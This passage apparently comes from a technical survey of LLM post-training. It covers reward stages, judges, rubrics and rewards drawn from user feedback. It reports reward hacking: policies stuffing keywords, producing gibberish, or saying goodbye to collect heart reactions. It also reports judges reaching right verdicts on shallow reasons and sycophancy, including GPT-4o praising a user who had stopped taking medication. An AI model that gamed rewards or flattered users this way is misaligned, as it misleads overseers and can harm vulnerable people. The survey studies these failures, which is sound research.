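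Tencent also trained reasoning first but kept correctness in the reward when it added preferences. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then both again on general tasks. The second round of fine-tuning reused some of the reasoning data. The reward in the second round of reinforcement learning combined correctness with a larger language model's judgement of style, coherence and adaptability. Both steps address forgetting directly, because the policy is still trained on reasoning while it learns to converse.

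### Alternating and mixing

NVIDIA has not settled on one order. It trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 30 billion parameters, with verifiable rewards first, then on preference feedback, then with verifiable rewards again. Each stage with verifiable rewards covered every subject at once, because training on one subject at a time often made the model worse at others, and it could not recover. This conflicts with the results of Nemotron-Cascade, where single-subject stages rarely did lasting harm. The evidence from Nemotron-Cascade is stronger because NVIDIA reported scores after every stage, but the two models differed in many other ways.

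Nano's preference stage relied on a generative reward model trained on human judgements and synthetic safety data. In Nemotron-Cascade, preference training had shortened the reasoning. In Nano it made the reasoning much longer, even though the reward model scored only the final answer. NVIDIA noted that most of these prompts needed little reasoning, and added a bonus for brevity:

$$\text{bonus}_i = 0.5\,(w_i - \bar w), \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

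Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the reasoning in rollout $i$, the minimum and maximum are taken over its group, and $\bar w$ is the group's average $w$. If three rollouts reason for 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, their bonuses are +0.25, 0 and −0.25, added to helpfulness scores that mostly run from 1 to 5. A second bonus of the same form applied to the length of the answer. The shortest responses earned a further reward only if their quality was among the best in the group. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. Preference training does not shorten reasoning by itself, so a developer who puts it first to make later stages more efficient also needs a tight length limit or a reward for brevity.

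For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA put a separate preference stage last to improve instruction following, robustness and overall conversation quality. NVIDIA had also used its generative reward model throughout the first stage, so the policy had already trained on preferences. That first stage combined 21 kinds of task, including mathematics, code, chat and safety, to keep performance from dropping on any one of them. Software repair had its own stage because its rollouts take so long that they would have delayed the other tasks. Nemotron 3 Ultra also had a stage that combined chat and safety with other tasks. Nemotron-Cascade 2 kept a separate preference stage but ran it only in thinking mode, to protect instruction following.

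Mixing all the tasks prevents one stage from overwriting another, but the developer has to choose the share of each kind of prompt. The policy also trains on the preference reward for the whole stage, which is safer with a reward model as strong as NVIDIA's than with the one DeepSeek limited to 400 steps.

### Evidence for one order over another

Most of these developers report what they did and why, but not how another order would have performed. Yin and colleagues are the exception. In their sequential runs, training with the verifier first gave slightly better mathematics results, and training with a math verifier last removed some of the chat gains. In NVIDIA's unpublished comparisons, the opposite order did better.

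The two results may be compatible. Yin and colleagues worked with models that did not reason at length, so preference training had no long traces to shorten. NVIDIA's models often reached their length limit before they finished, and preference training made them more concise, which gave every later stage a better starting point. If this is right, preference training should come first when a fine-tuned model is verbose, and the advantage of that order should disappear when the model already reasons concisely. Running both orders from a verbose model and a concise one, with the same total number of training steps, would test this.

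Until someone runs such a test, the strength of the reward model is a better basis for ordering the stages than any general rule. If the reward model is weak, the safest course is a short preference stage on prompts it can judge, with verifiable problems in the same batches or in a later stage. Preference training can come early and run longer with a strong reward model, as long as later verifier stages also reward the quality of the response. Either way, a developer needs to repeat the earlier benchmarks after every stage, including those the stage was not meant to change. The 20-point fall in IFEval was easy to repair because NVIDIA measured it before the next stage began.

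## Turning human judgements into criteria that can be checked

A preference stage can safely run longer when the reward model is hard to exploit. A good verifier is hard to exploit because it checks each response against a fixed standard, so several developers have tried to turn human judgements into fixed standards too. Some use human labels as an answer key and train a language-model judge to reproduce them. Others break written judgements into criteria that a response either satisfies or doesn't, such as "the email gives a date". In both cases a model usually still judges the responses during training, so the reward is only as reliable as that model.

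### Human labels as an answer key

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict, which a program can compare with a human label. A developer can therefore train the reward model the same way RLVR trains a policy on math problems.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training such a judge from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. Given a conversation and two possible replies, the judge generates an analysis of each reply's strengths and weaknesses. It then rates each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA used human labels from HelpSteer3 and part of Arena Human Preference, and added synthetic safety data. It trained the judge on every pair in both orders so that the judge would not learn to favour one position.

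NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO and the reward

$$R = -10\,I - |h_1 - h_1^*| - |h_2 - h_2^*| - |q - q^*|$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the judge's helpfulness scores, $q$ is its ranking, and the starred values are the labels. $I$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 for helpfulness and 2 for the ranking. A judge that outputs 4, 3 and 3 gets a reward of −2, and one that outputs 2, 4 and 5 gets −7. The reward therefore penalizes a near miss less than a reversed preference, whereas a pass-or-fail check would treat both as wrong.

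During training, the judge's accuracy rose steadily on two public tests of reward models, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

### Comparing sixteen rollouts in a circle

This judge compares two responses at a time, but GRPO needs a score for every rollout. NVIDIA sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, arranged them in a circle and compared each one with the next. This takes 16 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. Each rollout appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

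If the judge gives both responses the same helpfulness score, the ranking $q$ breaks the tie. The first response gains $3.5 - q$ points and the second loses the same amount. For example, two responses that both score 4, with a ranking of 3, end up with 4.5 and 3.5.

When each rollout is compared only with its two neighbours in the circle, its reward depends on two comparisons instead of 15. A rollout with two weak neighbours could look better than it would elsewhere in the circle, although the judge's fixed helpfulness scale should limit this effect.

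This training made the policy's reasoning longer until NVIDIA added bonuses for brevity. NVIDIA does not consider the longer reasoning reward hacking, because the policy was using more computation to score better, not deceiving the judge.

The bonuses are large compared with the helpfulness scores. If the judge's score puts a rollout in roughly the top fifth of its group, having both the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can gain it two points over the longest, as much as the difference between helpfulness scores of 3 and 5. A short but useless reply can gain only one point. All lengths are relative to other rollouts for the same prompt, so a long answer incurs no penalty when the question requires one.

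### Pairwise judging for creative writing

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a similar judge to train models at Alibaba to write in Chinese. They began with 30,000 pairs of texts from an in-house preference dataset and kept about 10,000, favouring those in which an ordinary reward model scored one text clearly higher than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote critiques to teach the judge the format, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the preference label whichever text came first. In reinforcement learning, the judge then received a reward of 1 for ranking a pair correctly and −1 for ranking it wrongly. The reward for a correct ranking was smaller if the judge's scores differed by less than two points out of ten.

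To train the policy, the researchers picked one rollout at random from each group as a reference. A rollout that the judge scored above the reference got an advantage of +1, and any other got −1. If nearly all the rollouts in a group got the same advantage, the researchers discarded the prompt, because the reference was probably unusually good or bad.

Training with the pairwise judge worked better than the judge's accuracy would suggest. On pairs of cultural and creative texts, the judge agreed with the label 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on far more data. But a policy trained against the ordinary reward model began to produce gibberish, and it added about seven times as much text justifying its own work as the policy trained with the judge. On an in-house test scored by another reward model, the policy trained with the judge averaged 3.84 and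 the other policy averaged 2.83. On WritingBench, a public benchmark, the policy that had produced gibberish scored higher, with 8.87 compared with 8.29.

Jia and colleagues changed both the judge and the update rule, so the experiment doesn't show which change prevented the collapse. Limiting every advantage to +1 or −1 may have helped by itself. When they started from a fine-tuned model instead, human evaluators saw little difference between the resulting policies. The evaluators preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge on 28 of 166 prompts, preferred the other on 18, and rated the two equal on 120, so the difference could be due to chance.

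### From a written comment to a score

A preference label records which response someone chose but not why. In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recovered the reasons from comments that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. The data covered 40,821 tasks, each with two responses and up to three comments per response. More than 7,000 people wrote the comments.

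In this invented example, a tenant asks a model for an email telling the landlord that the heating is broken. An annotator comments on the response: "Mostly helpful. It explains the fault clearly and stays polite, but it never says when the heating stopped working, and it asks for a repair three times." DeepSeek-V3 extracts criteria from the comment, quotes the words that support each one, and records whether the response satisfies it. AutoRule derived its rules mainly from a model's explanations instead of people's comments.

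| Criterion | Words in the comment | Satisfied? | Other two annotators | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of explanation | "explains the fault clearly" | Yes | Both mention it | Kept |
| Completeness of information | "never says when the heating stopped working" | No | Both mention it | Kept |
| Politeness | "stays polite" | Yes | Neither mentions it | Dropped |
| Avoidance of repetition | "asks for a repair three times" | No | One mentions it | Dropped |

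Wang and colleagues kept a criterion only if every other annotator had raised something similar, which rules out the last two. They measured similarity with a text-embedding model, so "accuracy" could match "correctness". They also removed criteria that the response only partly satisfied, quotations that did not match the comment, and the vague criterion of helpfulness.

These filters reduced 1.2 million extracted criteria to about 100,000, or 33,000 when matching criteria from different annotators count once. The remaining set has 1,414 distinct criteria, whereas earlier work on rule-based rewards for refusals used about ten. Three volunteers checked 126 samples, and the majority agreed with the extracted criterion and answer for 88.9% of them.

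The reward model learns to answer yes or no when given a prompt, a response and one criterion. Its score is the logarithm of the odds of a yes:

$$r = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

If the criterion for the heating email is completeness of information, a new email with a 90% probability of a yes scores 2.20, one with 50% scores 0 and one with 20% scores −1.39. Because the score is a real number, two emails that both deserve a yes can still receive different scores. In policy training, each example pairs a prompt with one criterion, and GRPO compares the scores of four rollouts. The criterion is not in the policy's input, so the policy cannot simply write to satisfy it.

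#### What the criteria added and cost

Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer immediately and Qwen3-32B to reason before answering. The table compares both with a Bradley–Terry model trained on human preferences between the same responses. They also built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs on which three annotators agreed, covering qualities such as clarity and repetition. A node-hour is one hour on eight H100 processors.

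| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Training cost (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | 30 |
| Criteria, immediate answer | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | 24 |
| Criteria, reasoning first | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | 512 |

Reasoning improved results on the two benchmarks that mainly test correctness but worsened them on PrincipleBench. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason about math and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as repetition.

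The criteria models also had an advantage in the benchmark tests, because Wang and colleagues supplied a suitable criterion for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the immediate-answer version dropped to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, where it was only two points above Bradley–Terry. Their criterion for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection to reasoning, so they may have chosen it because it scored well.

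They then trained Qwen3-32B with the reasoning version. Its score on Arena-Hard v2, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. Its WildBench score rose from 67.6 to 70.3, compared with 67.4 after training with Bradley–Terry. The reasoning version had both explicit criteria and the ability to reason, so the gain cannot be credited to the criteria alone.

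This improvement required much more computation. Training the reasoning judge took 17 times as much compute as training the Bradley–Terry model, and each judgement takes more than ten seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second. Training the policy took another 864 node-hours. Wang and colleagues also report that their model matches competitors such as o3-mini at under 5% of the inference cost. That figure reflects the low price of Qwen3-32B and excludes the cost of labels and training.

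### Checks from reference answers

RLVRR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards, does not use a judge during training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write reference answers to open-ended prompts and list the key points of each, with a few keywords per point. GPT-4o-mini also wrote short Python functions to check style, such as length and formatting. A program computes a content score and a style score, and the reward is their average.

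For each key point, the program finds the keywords in the reference and the response, keeping their order and any repetitions. If $K_z$ and $K_y$ are the two lists, the score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K_z \text{ and } K_y}{\max(|K_z|, |K_y|)}$$

and the content score is the average over all key points. Suppose the keywords in the reference are "heating", "Monday" and "repair". A response that uses each once in that order scores 1. One that uses them in the order "Monday", "heating", "repair" scores 2/3. A response that uses each word twice in a row contains the full sequence but has a list of six, so it scores 0.5.

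With 10,000 training prompts, Qwen2.5-3B-Base averaged 31.1 over five chat and instruction-following benchmarks. It averaged 28.8 when the reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, and 30.5 after fine-tuning on 100,000 reference answers without reinforcement learning. Most of the lead over the reward model came from the two instruction-following benchmarks, and the lead on AlpacaEval 2 was only 1.3 points.

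RLVRR also combined well with a math verifier. A model trained half on math problems with the verifier and half on open-ended prompts with RLVRR averaged 51.9 on six math benchmarks, the same as after training on math alone. Its chat average rose from 22.6 to 30.7. Using the reward model for the open-ended half gave averages of 50.4 on math and 28.2 on chat.

The calls to GPT-4o-mini cost $21.36. Scoring added 0.7% to the time of each training step, while the reward model added 8.3%. No person judged any of these responses. The rewards train the policy to cover the same points as GPT-4o-mini, so a better answer that makes different points would score poorly.

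Checklist rewards need no reference answer. A model writes a list of requirements for each prompt, and a judge checks the response against it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) proposed one such method. The method relies mostly on prompting fixed models to write and apply the checklists, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

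The claim in the title does not hold for every such method. Jiang and colleagues tested a related checklist method, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 28.3 with the checklist and 28.8 with the reward model. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 37.2 and 37.3. The checklist therefore did about as well as a strong reward model, without the preference labels needed to train one.

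### What nobody wrote down

Explicit criteria should reduce reward hacking by keeping irrelevant qualities from affecting the score. For example, if the judge has to decide only whether an email contains the essential information, the policy should gain nothing from flattery or padding. But the policy can still neglect relevant qualities that the criteria omit.

In the heating example, the filter dropped politeness because only one annotator mentioned it. An email that gives every detail but insults the landlord could therefore get full marks. People are especially unlikely to mention qualities they take for granted, so a list based on their comments may omit those qualities until a policy violates them. Requiring agreement between annotators removes personal quirks, but also valid observations that only one person made.

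One remedy is to add an overall score. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write weighted criteria for each prompt and a Qwen model write programs to check explicit constraints. They also had a language model rate the whole response from 0 to 10, because separate criteria can miss how qualities work together. If $s_r$ is the weighted share of criteria satisfied, $s_c$ is the share of programs passed and $s_g$ is the overall rating divided by 10, the reward is

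$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

If the insulting email satisfies every criterion and passes every program but gets an overall rating of 3, its reward with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.77. A polite email that satisfies 80% of the criteria, passes every program and gets an overall rating of 9 has a reward of 0.90. Without the overall rating, the insulting email would have the higher reward, 1.0 compared with 0.9.

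This combination raised the accuracy of the judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 80.0 to 85.1 on RewardBench v2, a test of reward models, and from 87.5 to 91.1 on RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which does not use written criteria, scored 84.1 and 92.8 on the same tests. Four policies trained with the combined reward gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points on average across five writing and instruction-following benchmarks. But the overall rating is the kind of opaque judgement that explicit criteria were meant to replace. Weng and colleagues reduced its weight during training, which also reduces the reward a policy can gain by exploiting it.

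Xu and colleagues instead learn the criteria from preference labels. They train one model to write criteria and another to apply them, updating one while keeping the other fixed. Both earn a reward when the final choice matches the label. The method improved average accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 4.7%, and it can find useful criteria that no annotator wrote down. It can also find bad ones, because if people in the dataset tended to choose longer responses, a criterion that rewards length would help predict their choices. Some of the public data used to prepare the two models came from UltraFeedback, so that data partly reflects the preferences of AI models.

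### Judges and rules that can be fooled

A policy can exploit even a complete list of criteria if it can get credit without satisfying them, including when a program does the checking. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordered keyword score in RLVRR with the share of keywords present, the policy learned to write extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible, and its benchmark average dropped from 31.1 to 17.8.

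A judge can make subtler mistakes, such as filling in an answer that the response left out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded responses to questions about images, using criteria written by several frontier models. When a criterion had a definite answer, the judge only extracted the value from the response, and a program compared it with the correct one. For other criteria, the judge decided how much credit to give. The judge could not fill in missing answers because it never saw the image, and it didn't see the correct values while extracting those in the response.

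To test these precautions, the researchers created 250 faulty responses of each type, including some designed to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The table shows how often the judge wrongly gave credit and its accuracy on ordinary responses, measured against labels from frontier models.

| Setup | Ordinary responses, accuracy | No final answer, wrong credit | Plausible but wrong, wrong credit | Designed to fool the judge, wrong credit |
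|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| No comparison by program | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Judge sees the correct values | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed, so the usual test of a judge would not have shown the difference. The faulty responses are more relevant to reinforcement learning, because a policy learns to repeat responses that the judge wrongly rewards. Even with every precaution, the judge gave undeserved credit in 18% of the hardest cases.

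Yu and colleagues also applied a pass-first rule to individual criteria. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two, so doing well on minor criteria cannot make up for a serious fault. Across three training datasets, the complete method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with verifying only the final answer.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

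A judge can also agree with people for reasons they would reject. To measure this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split annotators' comments from HelpSteer3 into separate reasons. They then asked 19 judge models to choose between the same responses and list five reasons each. Another model matched the two lists, counting each of the judge's reasons at most once. A judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that its own reasons matched.

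In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. People preferred the second of two responses because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that the second omitted a requested idea. OpenAI's o3 made the same choice and identified three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also chose correctly but identified none of them. It praised the emoji and the heading that labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. Across the whole test, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

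Training a judge only on its final choices made the problem worse. Rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of reasons containing praise for one response but no comparison with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Nemotron 3 Nano's judge may have the same weakness, because its reward depends on the scores and the format but not on the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, but their results show only that the judge learned shortcuts, not that it intended to deceive. Rationale consistency is an imperfect measure because a judge gets no credit for a valid reason the annotators didn't mention.

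To fix this, they multiply the reward for a correct choice by a score for the judge's reasons. This score, called average precision, is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them earlier. If humans gave four reasons and the judge finds two, it scores 0.42 when they are first and third on its list, but only 0.16 when they are fourth and fifth. A wrong choice earns nothing, however good the reasons are. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the judge began making choices that contradicted its own reasoning.

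The combined reward raised rationale consistency to 37.2% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. On creative writing, which the training data did not cover, consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, whereas training on choices alone lowered it to 16.8%. The judge trained with the combined reward was 82.0% accurate on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for a judge trained on choices alone. A policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the choices-only judge.

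This method requires people to write down their reasons as well as their choices. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, so letting a model write the reasons instead would risk training the judge on the same shortcuts.

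## Feedback from users instead of hired annotators

Most of the judgements that have shaped the rewards so far came from annotators, whom a developer recruited, paid and told what to look for. Users of a deployed chatbot also react to its answers. Their reactions cost little to collect, arrive in large numbers and concern requests that somebody really had. But only a small share of users react, and nobody has told them what a good answer is. They also often react before they can find out whether an answer is true or useful.

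### Ratings, follow-up messages, edits and accepted code

A rating is a deliberate click, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Ratings are easy to interpret but rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

Follow-up messages contain more feedback, but a person or model has to find it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% refined an earlier request or commented on the answer, and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b and a stricter definition, and classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative and 1% as positive. *WildFeedback* (2024) found feedback in 12.8%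 of WildChat's longer conversations, with 13,582 showing dissatisfaction and 5,447 satisfaction. The totals depend on whether a request for more detail counts as criticism, but all three papers found more complaints than praise.

Developers can also infer satisfaction from users' behaviour instead of their words. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used whether a user replied and how long the reply was. The theory is that dissatisfied people leave or write less, but people also leave when their problem has been solved.

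Edits are more informative because the user's final version shows what the answer should have been. Acceptance of suggested code is the most plentiful signal, since a programmer accepts or ignores every suggestion on the screen, but an ignored suggestion was not necessarily a bad one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of a commercial coding tool in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds. A good suggestion can therefore be recorded as rejected because the programmer was interrupted.

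### Turning a reaction into a reward

A reaction concerns one response that already exists, but training needs a score for every new rollout. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the reaction from the prompt and the response. Users seldom compare two answers to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss does not fit. Han and colleagues treated the problem as classification. If $c$ is 1 for a response that received a heart and 0 for any other, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a heart, the loss is

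$$-c\log p-(1-c)\log(1-p)$$

For a response that received a heart, a prediction of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61 and a prediction of 0.6 gives 0.51. Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on a million responses, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation. Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of the data. On later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart higher than one without in about 85% of comparisons.

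To measure how much accuracy is lost without pairs, they kept only one response from each of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. A classifier trained on these single responses was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the pairs. A more serious problem is that a missing heart doesn't mean the user disliked the message. Since 99.9% of messages get no heart, the model also learns which moments in a conversation prompt people to tap one.

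Messages allow finer distinctions. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b sort follow-ups into rejection, correction, engagement and satisfaction, which they numbered 1 to 4, and discarded the neutral ones. Their reward model predicts the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each level, and its score is

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5, halfway between a correction and engagement. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, which test resistance to misleading style, higher than any of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, lower than most of them.

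### When flattery earns more than a correct answer

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong or unwise. Rewarding user approval can teach it, as this invented example shows. A shopkeeper writes: "I raised my prices by 20% and then took 20% off, so customers pay what they did before. Clever, isn't it?" Customers now pay 4% less, because a price of 100 rises to 120 and then falls to 96. The policy writes four answers, and a reward model predicts the share of users who would approve of each. The table shows the GRPO advantages with approval alone, and with a pass-first reward in which approval counts only if a verifier finds the right percentage in the answer.

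| | Wrong, flattering | Wrong, neutral | Right, blunt | Right, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, approval alone | 1.52 | −0.51 | −1.18 | 0.17 |
| Verifier's score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage, approval after a pass | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.86 | 1.13 |

When user approval is the only reward, the policy learns to congratulate the shopkeeper on the mistake, and the blunt correction becomes the least likely answer. Adding the verifier makes both correct answers more likely than the congratulation, and approval then affects only which of the two the policy favors.

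Suppose the shopkeeper then asks whether to put all their savings into a second shop, and has clearly decided to do it. There is no answer key, because the right advice depends on their debts, family and appetite for risk, and the result will not be known for a year or more. A verifier could check the sums in a budget, but not whether the investment is sensible. The shopkeeper's approval is then the only reward, so the most encouraging answer gets the highest advantage. The developer needs a judgement from someone who isn't hoping for a yes, or a signal that arrives much later.

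Hired annotators have a milder form of the same bias. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews an analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of the annotators' choices. It also describes a test in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much rewards favour agreement in various models and datasets, and found that this predicts which way behaviour shifts during training.

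### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Its training rewards included user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down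 usually means something went wrong.

Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. But OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

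The release to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users. In one, a person said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

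In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account is more cautious and presents its findings as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings likely amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to Georgetown Law, one of OpenAI's model designers also said that the standing instructions at launch had unintended effects.

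Neither account gives the weight of the new reward or results for a version trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against this failure, because OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in such tests, and a model that has learned to please raters will do well on them. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to its testers' judgments.

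### How much sycophancy predates preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual explanation of sycophancy, that models learn it from preferences, on three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every training stage. The table shows the two models whose training ended with RLVR. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the Perez tests measure how often it sides with the user's opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing in personal matters. AI judges scored all three tests, and higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

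| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preferences | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across all three models, it raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Five of the six scores rose during training with verifiable rewards, one by 11.7 points. A verifier discourages sycophancy only if the prompts invite agreement with something false, as the shopkeeper's does. Ordinary math problems don't, because they contain no mistaken user.

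These results do not show that user ratings are harmless, because Tülu 3's preference labels came from GPT-4o. Unlike the shopkeeper, GPT-4o had no beliefs of its own at stake in the conversations it judged.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta has published the most detailed experiment with ratings from real users. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions because they predicted whether people kept using the chatbot. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's messages that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase for thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds.

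Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three kinds of prompt, each with its own reward model. The reward models for helpfulness and safety were trained on annotators' comparisons, and the third was trained on users' heart reactions. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 while the weight on heart reactions varied. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the resulting models, and each model received at least a million prompts.

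| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, relative change | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score from reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The last row shows the exploit the policy learned. People often tap a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The policy trained with the highest weight on hearts began closing conversations that users didn't want to end. When a user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye and wished them a fantastic day. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which is similar to the pass-first reward.

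The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person could write many of them.

The reward model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the main change the researchers saw was a more cheerful tone, so hearts reflected a real user preference, but mostly one for warmth.

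### Models that single out susceptible users

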